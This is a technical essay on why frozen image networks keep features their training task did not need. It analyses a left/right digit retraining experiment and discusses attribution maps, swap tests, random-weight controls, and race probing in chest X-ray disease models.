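Alice fits a weight vector $w$, with a penalty on its squared length, and her backbone outputs the single number $w \cdot x$. Bob keeps $w$ and fits only a multiplier $v'$, so he predicts with $\sigma(v'\, w \cdot x)$. When $\alpha = 0$ and $k = 1$, Alice's weights are proportional to $[1, 0]$ and Bob does no better than chance. Her weights move towards $[1, 1]$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and towards $[1, -1]$ as $\alpha$ approaches −1.

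The shift that Mohamud and Brink attribute to the correlation between $x_2$ and the feature Alice needs also depends on the weight penalty. Her label depends only on $x_1$, so with unlimited data and no penalty the best weights are $[1, 0]$ for every $\alpha$ strictly between −1 and 1. The penalty moves some weight to $x_2$ because two moderate weights on similar features have a smaller squared length than one large weight. With least squares in place of logistic regression and a penalty of $0.1\,\lVert w \rVert^2$, the weight on $x_2$ is 6% of the weight on $x_1$ at $\alpha = 0.5$, 31% at $\alpha = 0.9$, and equal to it at $\alpha = 1$. A penalty one tenth as large reduces the 31% to under 5%.

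Bob can do well on the downstream task while relying entirely on the upstream feature, $x_1$. If Alice's backbone outputs only $x_1$, and $x_1$ is correlated with $x_2$, then $x_1$ helps to predict Bob's label and his accuracy rises above chance. But his output doesn't change when someone alters $x_2$ and holds $x_1$ fixed.

Negative correlations also help Bob if he retrains. When $\alpha$ is negative, Alice's unchanged model gives him below-chance accuracy, but retraining can correct this with a negative $v'$, which reverses every prediction.

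With many features, a weak correlation between individual features is enough. In one version of the model, each of Alice's features is correlated with just one of Bob's, and the correlation between the two sums that determine the labels is $\alpha$ whatever the value of $k$. In a version meant to resemble groups of correlated pixels, every feature is correlated with every other. For positive $\alpha$ the correlation between the sums is then

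$$\frac{\alpha k}{1 - \alpha + \alpha k}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the correlation between Alice's sum and Bob's is 0.05 for $k = 1$, 0.34 for $k = 10$ and 0.84 for $k = 100$. With more features, the independent variation averages out while the shared part accumulates, so Alice's sum becomes a good substitute for Bob's.

### Two digits side by side

Each image in the main experiment has one digit on the left and one on the right. Alice trains on whole images labeled with the left digit, and Bob retrains her output layer on whole images labeled with the right digit.

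The digits come from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in white on black, and SVHN, which contains colour photographs of house numbers. An SVHN image may show several digits, but its label is the one in the centre (*Fast convolutional neural networks on FPGAs with hls4ml*, 2021). Mohamud and Brink used all four combinations, naming the left side first: MNIST-MNIST, MNIST-SVHN, SVHN-MNIST and SVHN-SVHN. They enlarged the MNIST digits to match SVHN, so every combined image was 32 pixels high and 64 wide, with three colour channels.

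A parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 controls the pairing of left and right images. The procedure picks a left image, then with probability $\beta$ picks a right image showing the same digit. Otherwise it picks the right image independently of the left one.

The correlation between the labels equals $\beta$, and the proof is short. For a digit $A$, let $X$ be 1 if the left digit is $A$ and 0 otherwise, and define $Y$ in the same way for the right digit. If all ten digits are equally common, $X$ and $Y$ each have mean $1/10$ and variance $9/100$. Both equal 1 with probability

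$$E[XY] = \frac{1}{10}\left(\beta + \frac{1-\beta}{10}\right) = \frac{1 + 9\beta}{100} .$$

Subtracting the product of the means, $1/100$, leaves a covariance of $9\beta/100$. Dividing by the variance gives

$$\operatorname{corr}(X, Y) = \frac{9\beta/100}{9/100} = \beta .$$

This is the correlation between "the left digit is 3" and "the right digit is 3". For two different digits, such as 3 on the left and 7 on the right, the same calculation gives $-\beta/9$.

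Mohamud and Brink tested two architectures. The fully connected network flattens the image into 6,144 numbers and passes them through hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. The convolutional network has six convolutional layers, with 32 filters in the first and 1,024 in the last, followed by fully connected layers of 1,024 and 512 units. Bob's head receives 512 numbers in both networks, which makes possible the kind of cancellation that the linear model's single number rules out.

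Alice trained for 15 epochs of stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, with 60,000 newly sampled images per epoch in batches of 256. Bob trained for 10 epochs with a learning rate that fell from 0.3 to zero. Testing used another 60,000 images.

### What Bob's accuracy shows

Bob's accuracy rises with $\beta$. It would do so even if the right half of the image had no effect on his model. A head that simply repeated Alice's answer would be correct whenever the two digits matched, which happens with probability

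$$\beta + \frac{1 - \beta}{10} = \frac{1 + 9\beta}{10},$$

assuming she read every left digit correctly. That is 10% at $\beta = 0$, 55% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 100% at $\beta = 1$. A rising curve therefore shows that the tasks overlap but doesn't show which digit Bob's model relies on.

Accuracy is more informative at $\beta = 0$, where the left digit carries no information about Bob's label, so any genuine improvement over guessing must come from the right digit. Bob's accuracy was above the 10% expected from random guessing, and at low $\beta$ he did better with the convolutional network than with the fully connected one. Mohamud and Brink explain that Alice's network starts with random weights and that some sensitivity to the right half survives her training.

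Ten percent may be too low a baseline for guessing when the right half is an SVHN image. MNIST's digits are close to evenly distributed, but *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) reports that the digit 1 makes up 19% of SVHN's unlabelled training images and 20% of its test images. If the pairing procedure kept these proportions, a head that always answered "1" would score 19 or 20% without using the image. The derivation of $\beta$ assumes equal proportions, under which constant guessing would score 10%.

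Mohamud and Brink also froze only the first few layers of Alice's network and had Bob retrain everything above them, for several choices of the cut-off. Retraining more layers improved Bob's accuracy, but by less at high $\beta$. They infer that Alice's deeper layers are more useful to Bob when the tasks are more correlated.

They also conjecture that, conversely, Bob could estimate an unknown correlation from how much accuracy he loses by retraining only the last layers. This seems risky as a diagnostic. The two architectures gave Bob different accuracies at $\beta = 0$, so the loss depends on the network as well as the correlation. At $\beta = 1$, Alice's and Bob's tasks have the same answers, which leaves little for the retrained layers to improve even if the deeper frozen layers contain almost nothing about the right digit.

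### Starting the unneeded weights at zero

If the right digit remains in Alice's representation because of the random starting weights, removing those weights should remove the digit. Mohamud and Brink tested this on the fully connected network. Before Alice trained, they set to zero every first-layer weight connected to a pixel in the right half of the image. They call this an oracle initialisation because choosing those pixels requires information Alice would not have in practice.

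After retraining the output layer, Bob's accuracy at $\beta = 0$ was similar to that with random initialisation, at about 49% on MNIST-MNIST, 20% on MNIST-SVHN, 69% on SVHN-MNIST and 19% on SVHN-SVHN. The two results with SVHN on the right are about what always guessing the most common digit would achieve under SVHN's natural proportions. The 49% and 69% are far above what guessing could achieve, since MNIST digits are almost equally common.

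Random initial weights therefore can't be the whole explanation. Mohamud and Brink note that gradient descent moved the zeroed weights slightly, and that was enough for Bob. Each update to a first-layer weight multiplies an error signal by the pixel's value. At $\beta = 0$ the right-half pixels are uncorrelated with Alice's errors, so the updates have no consistent direction, but they don't cancel exactly in a batch of 256 images. The weights drift, which adds some information about the right digit to the representation. This may also explain why Bob did better when Alice had SVHN on the left. She misread about a fifth of those images, and larger errors would have produced larger random updates.

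The paper's conclusion describes Bob as recovering features that Alice had completely wiped. No output layer can recover features that are completely gone, so Bob's 49% is evidence that the features still contained information about the right digit.

Alice's own test accuracies, in percent, show what her network gained or lost from the right half:

| Images | β = 0, random start | β = 0, zero start | β = 1, random start | β = 1, zero start |
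|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MNIST | 97.76 | 98.13 | 99.53 | 99.59 |
| MNIST-SVHN | 97.85 | 97.99 | 98.28 | 98.18 |
| SVHN-MNIST | 77.74 | 79.43 | 98.41 | 98.55 |
| SVHN-SVHN | 78.89 | 79.99 | 88.24 | 88.03 |

At $\beta = 0$ the zero start improved Alice's accuracy in all four combinations, by 0.14 to 1.69 percentage points. So with random initial weights, her network probably relied a little on a digit that was useless to her and lost accuracy as a result. But the gains are small, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs.

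The accuracies in the SVHN-MNIST row show strong reliance even without an attribution method. Alice's accuracy rose from about 78% at $\beta = 0$ to above 98% at $\beta = 1$, although the house numbers she labeled were no easier to read. The improvement must have come from the handwritten digit on the right, which always matched her label at $\beta = 1$.

Bob's results don't allow a similar inference about the left digit. His accuracy at $\beta = 0$ shows that the right digit affects his predictions, but it only weakly limits how much the left digit affects them. If replacing the left image changes Bob's prediction, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong, because the right digit is the same in both. The fraction of predictions that change is therefore at most $2(1 - q)$, where $q$ is Bob's accuracy. An accuracy of 98% would limit this fraction to 4%, but at 69% the limit is 62%,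 and at 49% there is no limit.

### Integrated gradients on the two halves

For more direct evidence, Mohamud and Brink retrained only the output layer of the convolutional networks for Bob's case, then computed integrated gradients with a black baseline.

At $\beta = 0$, the example maps for Alice's network were almost blank on the right. Bob's maps picked up the digit on the right but kept most of the attribution that Alice's maps gave to the left. Mohamud and Brink suggest that this is probably because Bob can adapt the network only in limited ways. At $\beta = 1$, Alice's maps showed more attribution on the right half, most clearly when it contained an MNIST digit. In the fully connected network with random initial weights, by contrast, Alice's maps covered the digit on the right even at $\beta = 0$, and the zero start removed most of that attribution.

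Mohamud and Brink also took 1,000 images from each combination at $\beta = 0$ and at $\beta = 1$. For each image, they averaged the integrated gradients over the left half and over the right half, then plotted a histogram of the averages for each half. Alice's two histograms were separate at $\beta = 0$ and overlapped at $\beta = 1$, while Bob's overlapped at both. They interpret this as a sign that Bob's network relies strongly on Alice's features even when the tasks are uncorrelated.

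The comparison between Alice and Bob at $\beta = 0$ is somewhat informative, because only the heads differ and Bob's clearly gives more attribution to the right half than Alice's does. The comparison is much less informative at $\beta = 1$. The two labels are identical for every image, so Bob is fitting Alice's task again and should end up with similar maps.

The difficulty is in getting from overlapping histograms to strong reliance on the left digit. Suppose Bob's score for some class is a sum of two parts, $g(\text{left}) + r(\text{right})$. Linearity and completeness then give the left half a total attribution of

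$$g(\text{left}) - g(\text{black}),$$

which is the change in score from blacking out the left half. What matters for reliance is how much $g$ changes from one digit to another. The following made-up heads show how far apart these can be. In each one, $g$ and $r$ are zero for a black half, and where two values appear they are equally common.

| Left half contributes | Right half contributes | Average attribution, left and right | Largest change from swapping the left digit |
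|---|---|---|---|
| always 2 | 0 or 4 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0 or 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| −3 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 0 and 2 | 6 |

The head in the top row responds to whether there is a digit on the left, but not to which digit it is. Its average attributions are the same as those in the middle row, where the left digit matters as much as the right. In the bottom row, the left half matters more than the right, but its average attribution is zero because its contributions cancel across images.

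The histograms contain more information than their averages. In this additive case, the spread of the left histogram tracks how much $g$ varies between images, so it indicates reliance better than the overlap with the right histogram does. But a real network's score is not a simple sum of two parts, and the spread mixes several functions if the class under study changes from image to image.

A black baseline also makes it harder to compare the two halves of a mixed MNIST-SVHN image. It gives zero attribution to the black background of an MNIST digit, while most of an SVHN photograph isn't black and can receive attribution. Differences in attribution between the halves therefore partly reflect the type of picture in each.

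An experiment with watermarks suggests how much the look of a region can matter. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each class in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it no longer predicted the class, while the networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both kinds of test data.

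This difference barely affected the attributions. Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. For integrated gradients, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 64% of the variance in this ratio across all three kinds of network. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained 2%. When they reversed the colour encoding, so that bright pixels had low values, the watermark lowered the integrated gradients ratio in the networks trained with watermarks instead of raising it. The reversal didn't change the pictures, and it didn't materially change the networks' accuracy.

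White strokes on a black background are about as salient as a watermark, so some attribution to the left digit is likely whether or not Bob's head relies on it. Clark and colleagues' result doesn't fully carry over, though, because they took absolute values before averaging and compared separately trained networks instead of two heads on one backbone. Alice's histograms also changed between $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ even though the digits were equally salient, so salience can't explain everything that Mohamud and Brink found. Attribution maps from random heads would help separate the effect of salience from what Bob's head learned.

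### Why reliance on the left digit would be a cost

At $\beta = 0$ the left image is independent of both the right image and Bob's label, so the ideal prediction from all the pixels depends only on the right image. The left image can't help as a suppressor variable either, as age does when it is used to correct blood pressure, because it carries no information about the right image's pixels.

The cost of relying on the left digit follows from the shape of the logarithm. Write $p(y \mid x_L, x_R)$ for the probability that Bob's model gives to the correct label $y$, given the left image $x_L$ and the right image $x_R$. Now average this probability over many left images while keeping the right one:

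$$\bar p(y \mid x_R) = E_{x_L}\big[\,p(y \mid x_L, x_R)\,\big].$$

Because $-\log$ is a convex function,

$$-\log \bar p(y \mid x_R) \;\le\; E_{x_L}\big[-\log p(y \mid x_L, x_R)\big].$$

The left side is the cross-entropy loss of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the average loss of Bob's actual predictions. They are equal only if the probability of the correct label doesn't vary with the left image. For example, if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 next to one left digit and 0.3 next to another, and the two digits are equally common, the average loss is 0.65. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.6 and a loss of 0.51, so sensitivity to the left digit raises the loss by 0.14.

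Anyone with Bob's model could calculate this gap without retraining anything. But the gap would not necessarily mean Bob made a mistake, because even the best available head may depend on the left digit, as in the one-coordinate example.

### What swapping the left digit would settle

The swap test here replaces the left image with one showing a different digit and checks whether Bob's prediction changes. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used a similar test on images that stack an MNIST digit with a photograph of a car or a truck. Either part was enough to identify the class. They replaced one part with a random draw from the dataset, independent of the label, and measured performance again. Randomising the digit reduced the AUC to 0.5, the level of guessing, while randomising the vehicle left it at 1.0, so the networks relied entirely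 on the digit.

At $\beta = 0$, a test of Bob's reliance on the left digit has to count how many predictions change when that digit is randomly swapped, or measure how far the scores move. Performance would be the wrong measure because the left digit is already random with respect to his label, so the swapped images have the same distribution as the originals. Some predictions go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but his expected accuracy stays the same however much he relies on the left digit.

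Swapping digits is otherwise an unusually clean test at $\beta = 0$, because every combination of left and right digits occurs in training. The swapped image is therefore familiar to the network, whereas it would be unfamiliar at $\beta = 1$. For values of $\beta$ in between, mismatched pairs occur and accuracy is again a useful measure. If Bob's model relied only on the left digit, randomising that digit would reduce the model's accuracy to chance.

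Swapping the right digit in the same way would give a rate to compare with the left digit's. If 5% of predictions changed with the left digit and 80% with the right, the overlapping histograms would have been misleading, and Bob's errors would mostly come from a weak or distorted signal about his own digit. Similar rates would support Mohamud and Brink's interpretation. Replacing a left 3 with a different handwritten 3 would help separate sensitivity to the digit's identity from sensitivity to slant or stroke width.

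Even a large effect would not establish why Bob's head depends on the left digit. The representation might mix the digits together, or 10 epochs of gradient descent might be too few to find the best head. Training the head to convergence and repeating the swaps would distinguish between these explanations.

### Cats and dogs, camels and beds

Mohamud and Brink also returned to the photographs of the original story. Alice trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to tell cats from dogs on 20,000 images, and reached about 94% accuracy. Bob had four tasks, each with two equally common classes from the Open Images collection:

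| Bob's task | Training images | Test images | Presumed correlation with Alice's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel or bed | 1,348 | 338 | High |
| Coffee or coin | 2,296 | 574 | Low |
| Cattle or bed | 3,680 | 920 | High |
| Coffee or bread | 3,680 | 920 | Low |

The presumed correlations are a matter of common sense. Photographers tend to find dogs, camels and cattle outdoors, and cats and beds indoors.

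Bob first used Alice's network unchanged, with her two outputs standing for his two classes. It performed very well on the two tasks with beds and slightly worse than chance on the two with coffee. Retraining the output layer improved results on all four tasks, especially the two with coffee. Mohamud and Brink also suggest that a larger dataset increases the benefit of retraining, but their comparisons change the classes as well as the dataset size, from camels to cattle and from coins to bread.

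When Bob uses Alice's network unchanged, his model relies on the same features as hers because it is the same model. Her "dog" score may respond to grass and sky, as the story assumes, or to long muzzles and legs, which camels and cattle share with dogs more than with cats. If it responds to muzzles and legs, the model's success on camels has little to do with the scene. Testing the model on a photograph of a camel in a bedroom, both before and after Bob retrains the output layer, would help distinguish the two explanations.

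## Why does a frozen network carry features its first task did not need?

When the two tasks are uncorrelated, the right digit doesn't help predict Alice's labels. But when that digit came from MNIST, Bob's new head, using her frozen network, still identified it far more often than chance. Random starting weights explain part of this, but the zero-start test showed that they can't explain all of it. Training also removes less of the unneeded information than one might expect, and convolutional filters apply what they learn on one half of the image to the other half.

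### What an untrained network passes on

Consider one unit in the first hidden layer of a fully connected network. Before training it computes $z = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where the weights $w_i$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If image $x'$ replaces image $x$, the average squared change in $z$ over random draws of the weights is

$$E\big[(z' - z)^2\big] = \sigma^2 \sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2 .$$

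This formula does not depend on Alice's task. On average, an untrained unit responds equally strongly to a new digit on the left or the right if both change the pixels by the same amount. Later layers respond similarly to changes in the units below them, though the activation function removes some detail whenever it sets negative values to zero.

A linear head can read a feature from such random responses if there are enough of them. Kutluozen and colleagues state the condition as a proposition, based on older work on random features. As the number of random features grows, the similarity computed from them for each pair of inputs approaches a fixed function, called a kernel. If that kernel is flexible enough to express the feature, some linear readout can recover the feature to any desired accuracy, given enough units. The proposition doesn't give the number of units needed, and the identity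 of a digit is a far more complicated function of the input than the two smooth factors in their simulation.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured which features untrained image networks preserve, using synthetic images whose features they could make relevant or irrelevant to a task. In one dataset, many copies of a small letter form the outline of a large letter, so the large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. In another, called Trifeature, each image has one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Hermann and Lampinen used AlexNet and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks that were standard at the time, and trained linear probes on a layer's activations to find out which features it contained.

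Probes could decode many features before the networks had any training. They decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. In the letter images, they identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% of the time from ResNet-50, where chance was 4.3%. Accuracy fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers, which the researchers had narrowed to 95 units for this dataset, but stayed above chance.

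### Training removes only part of it

Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks to classify one feature while the others varied independently of the label. The relevant feature became more decodable than before training, unless it was already at the ceiling. The irrelevant features became less decodable but stayed above chance, which Hermann and Lampinen call partial suppression.

The removal is incomplete partly because most of the representation has no effect on the upstream loss. Alice's softmax depends only on the differences between ten class scores, and the weight vectors for those differences span at most nine of the 512 dimensions in her representation. Variation in the remaining 503 leaves her predictions unchanged, so her loss doesn't penalise it directly. Suppression still happens there because the same lower layers feed all 512 dimensions, so a change that keeps the right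 digit out of those nine dimensions will often weaken it in the others too.

Training can even add information to the dimensions that the output layer ignores. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, chose random directions in the representation, removed any component to which the final output layer responds, and tracked the information they carried during training. In a network that fills in missing image patches, these directions became more informative about the size of the network's final error on each patch, and the share of variance explained by a single direction rose from 0.08% to 1%. The share rose from 1.7% to 5.2% in a network that estimates surface orientation, but stayed near zero in an image classifier. The size of an error is a different kind of property from a digit in the picture, so this is only indirect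 evidence about Bob's case.

In Mohamud and Brink's experiment, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, was far too weak to remove unneeded weights. Their learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.0005 shrink a weight by a fraction of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per step, and their momentum setting makes the effect about ten times larger. Over Alice's roughly 3,500 steps, a weight that receives no other updates loses less than 2% of its size. If all the weights into a unit shrink together, batch normalisation cancels even that loss by rescaling the unit's activity.

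Kutluozen and colleagues used much stronger weight decay in their simulation. At a constant learning rate, their settings would reduce an unused weight to about 2% of its initial size. With this decay, the two factors that the network had to output accounted for 99% of the variance in its representation, compared with 78% without decay. A linear readout recovered both factors perfectly in either case, so the difference did not show up in decodability. However, the simulated inputs had no irrelevant factor like a second digit. The decay instead removed curved, redundant variation in the two relevant factors.

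### Simple features survive more easily

Features that a linear layer can read more easily before training tend to remain easier to read afterward. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode than before training, even though it would have been enough to solve the task.

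A feature gained little decodability from being correlated with the relevant one. The researchers varied the probability that, for example, an image's colour was the one paired with its shape. Suppression stayed roughly constant as this probability rose, until at 0.9 the correlated feature became slightly more decodable than in the untrained network. With ten values per feature, 0.9 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.89 in Mohamud and Brink's experiment. Bob's rising accuracy at moderate $\beta$ may therefore come more from the overlap between the labels than from any extra information about the right digit in Alice's representation.

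In a third experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on 32-bit strings. The first 16 bits contained an "easy" feature that a single linear layer could compute, while the other 16 contained a "difficult" feature that required an exclusive-or, which no linear layer can compute. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the difficult one matched it 90% of the time. They showed this by making each feature uninformative in turn at test time.

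The easy feature could be decoded from the last hidden layer even when it was useless for the task, but the difficult feature could be decoded reliably only when the network used it. A single bit from either half of the input could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy, whether or not that half's feature mattered for the task. A frozen network can therefore keep the bits that make up an unneeded feature without keeping the combination of them that a new output layer would need.

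This fits Bob's results on the fully connected network, where he could often read an unneeded digit from MNIST but not from SVHN. A linear classifier can identify most MNIST digits from their pixels, but SVHN's photographed house numbers need several layers of processing first. If Alice's network mainly passes on a scrambled version of the right half, Bob could still read a handwritten digit from it, but not a house number.

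### Convolutional filters work on both halves

A convolutional network can do some of that missing processing. Each filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. If training on the left digit produces a filter that responds to curved strokes, the same filter responds to curved strokes on the right. Alice's network can't remove the filter from one side of the image and keep it on the other.

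The fully connected layers that follow can use position more easily. Mohamud and Brink's convolutional network halves the height and width of its feature maps three times, so a 32-by-64 image becomes a grid of roughly 4 by 8 positions. The left and right digits still occupy separate parts of this grid when it reaches the first fully connected layer. That layer can learn to give the right half less weight, but it starts with random weights on both halves, and it receives strokes and shapes rather than raw pixels. Mohamud and Brink attribute the transfer in convolutional networks to the convolutional layers' weight sharing, which would explain why Bob did better with the convolutional network at low $\beta$.

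Many later networks, including ResNet-50, average each filter's response over all positions before the output layer. The left and right digits therefore contribute to the same averages (2,048 of them in ResNet-50). To ignore the right digit, the earlier layers must make some filters respond differently on each side, which is not easy with convolution.

### When training does discard the feature

*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) reports networks that lost an irrelevant feature almost completely. In its main task, taken from neuroscience, a subject sees a checkerboard of red and green squares, decides which colour dominates, and reaches for the target of that colour, which is randomly placed on the left or the right. The network must use the dominant colour to find the correct direction, but it no longer needs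 the colour once it has the direction.

They measured "usable information" by training a small neural network to decode a variable $Y$ from a layer's activations $Z$:

$$I_u(Z; Y) = H(Y) - L_{\mathrm{CE}} .$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ beforehand and $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the decoder's cross-entropy loss on test data, both in bits. The three-unit last hidden layer of one network ended with the maximum one bit of information about the direction and almost none about the colour. In a larger network with ten colours and ten directions, the colour information was again close to zero, but with 20 colours a small amount remained.

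The width of the last layer is an obvious difference from Alice's network, since three units leave little room for anything unneeded. But Kleinman and colleagues found the same loss of information in a ResNet-18 with 512 units in its last layer. They trained it to say whether a CIFAR-10 photograph belonged to an even-numbered or an odd-numbered class. Information about which of the ten classes it was rose early in training, then fell around epoch 100 until nothing remained beyond the even-odd label. This happened only with small batches and large learning rates:

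| Network | Units in last hidden layer | Learning rate | Batch size | Unneeded feature after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 2 colours | 3 | 0.05 | 32 | About zero |
| Checkerboard, 20 colours | 20 | 0.5 | 128 | A little left |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.1 | 128 | About zero |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.1 | 256 or more | Retained |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.01 | 128 | Retained |
| Mohamud and Brink, fully connected | 512 | 0.001 | 256 | Retained |

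Kleinman and colleagues credit noise in the training updates with pushing a network towards a representation that keeps only what the task needs. Small batches make the updates noisier, and large learning rates amplify the noise. The ratio of learning rate to batch size was 200 times smaller for Alice's network than for the ResNet-18 that lost the class information. Alice also stopped training after 15 epochs. Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature networks trained for 90 epochs, but on only 3,430 images, so they made about 4,800 updates, while the ResNet-18 had made about 39,000 by epoch 100. I suspect much of the disagreement between these studies is due to differences in training length, learning rate and batch size, though no single experiment varies all of these settings together.

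Some of the disagreement may come from a difference in units, since "above chance" and "nearly zero information" can describe the same network. Suppose a decoder identifies one of ten equally common digits 20% of the time, twice the chance rate, and spreads its errors evenly. It recovers only 0.06 of a possible 3.32 bits, which would look like zero on a graph. The difference in units does not explain Bob's 49% accuracy on MNIST-MNIST, which implies at least 0.7 bits.

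The starting weights also mattered in the checkerboard task. When Kleinman and colleagues trained a network for 20 epochs to report the colour and then switched it to reporting the direction, the final representation kept substantial colour information. Hermann and Lampinen likewise found that a network trained on one visual task resembled an untrained network more than it did one trained on a different task. Training seems to find a solution near the starting weights, and features already present tend to stay unless something removes them.

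### Predicting race from a disease model

Researchers in medical imaging have used Bob's procedure to look for hidden biases. They train a new head on a disease model to predict a patient's race or sex. Gichoya and colleagues had earlier found that this works for race in chest X-rays, and concluded that disease models risk using race in their decisions.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, asked whether that conclusion follows. They trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect 14 conditions in the CheXpert collection of 127,118 scans. They then trained new heads to predict race on four frozen backbones. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each group from the other two:

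| Frozen backbone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet backbone had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned to detect race in one. The second disease model was trained only on White patients, so race could not have helped it predict disease. Both models' features predicted race about as well as those of the disease model trained on all patients.

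A new head's success therefore doesn't show whether the original model relied on the features that the new head uses. In the two-coordinate example, Alice's head outputs only $a$, but a new head can still use $b$. If $a$ is disease and $b$ is race, race is fully decodable from the disease model's representation, but changing $b$ would not affect the diagnosis.

A model can rely on a feature that no probe can recover, so Glocker and colleagues go slightly too far when they describe a positive probe result as necessary, though not sufficient, for showing that a model uses the information. Let $a$ and $c$ be independent features that are each $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the representation be the single number $h = ac$. Flipping $a$ always flips the output, so the model relies on $a$. But $h$ is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$ for either value of $a$, so no head can recover $a$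 from it. Such perfect balance is probably rare in practice, so a failed probe is still decent evidence against reliance.

To look for reliance more directly, they plotted the directions along which the representation varied most. Patients with disease were clearly separated from those without, but there was no obvious grouping by race or sex. In statistical tests, they did find some association between race and the disease scores. They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but warned that a weak dependence might not be visible in the plots.

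*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* extends the retraining test to dermatology and ophthalmology, where frozen disease models also contain substantial information about age, race and sex. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much such information matters for prediction from chest X-rays. They took six frozen pretrained models, removed the part of each representation that a linear regression could predict from a patient attribute, and trained new heads for ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs.

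| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average loss of AUC for the findings after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the least decodable of the three attributes, yet removing it caused the largest loss. The strength of the statistical association between an attribute and a finding explained about half the variation in these losses, and decodability explained very little more. Because Kim and colleagues retrained the head after each removal, a loss near zero shows only that a retrained head can perform about as well without information about the patient's sex, and the original head may still have used that information.

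### An untrained backbone as a control

Every claim about pretrained features needs a control like the random-weights row in Glocker and colleagues' table. For this control, researchers freeze the same architecture with random weights and train the same kind of head on the same examples. The difference between the scores of the heads on the pretrained and random networks estimates how much pretraining contributed. For race in the chest X-rays, this difference is 0.05 to 0.11 AUC, much less than the 0.28 to 0.30 by which the disease model exceeds guessing.

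*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for comparing a trained language model with a random network of the same architecture. This separates what the model computed from what was already present in its input, which a comparison with random guessing mixes up. One experiment tests whether a language model represents where places are in the world. It compares the pretrained model with 100 versions that keep the learned word embeddings but have random weights in all the layers above. The final layers of the pretrained model did better than these versions by about 25 standard deviations. Because the random versions keep the embeddings, the comparison measures only what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested the contribution of pretraining as a whole.

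Pretrained features are not always more useful than untrained ones. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) compared six models pretrained on recordings of brain activity with untrained versions of the same models. With the backbones frozen and the layer chosen on validation data, the untrained version matched or beat the pretrained one in half of the pairs on sleep staging and emotion recognition. On emotion recognition, none of the six pretrained models beat a logistic regression on the signal's power in five frequency bands.

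The same control would separate two explanations for Bob's 49% accuracy. If a head on Alice's untrained network read the right digit 80% of the time, Bob's 49% would mean that her training had suppressed it. If that head read the right digit only 20% of the time, her training must have made it easier to read, whether through random drift or through features that happen to suit both digits. The control needs several random draws, because each one gives the head different features.

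In the X-ray table, the disease model predicts race better than the random-weights control, but the ImageNet model, trained on everyday photographs, has the same advantage. The advantage over random weights therefore doesn't show that disease training taught the model something about race. A backbone trained on an unrelated task is a useful second control because it accounts for the general benefit of having learned to process images.

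### Unneeded features in large pretrained models

The 2020 experiments used networks with one narrow task, so it was clear which features were irrelevant. Large pretrained models learn from captions or from the images themselves, and almost any visible feature might help with that, so it is less surprising that they keep so much. *IRIS* (2026) reports that a linear readout explains more than 95% of the variance in a pattern's orientation, in every layer of every vision transformer it examined. In some later layers, orientation no longer determined which images had similar representations, but the readout recovered it just as well.

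Further training can reduce what linear probes can read from a network's features. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) compares image encoders before and after their integration into models that handle both images and text. It tests how well linear probes can identify objects and their typical colours, such as yellow for a banana, from greyscale pictures. Accuracy fell for the encoders of Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, which both started from CLIP, but PaliGemma's encoder largely kept its original pattern of results.

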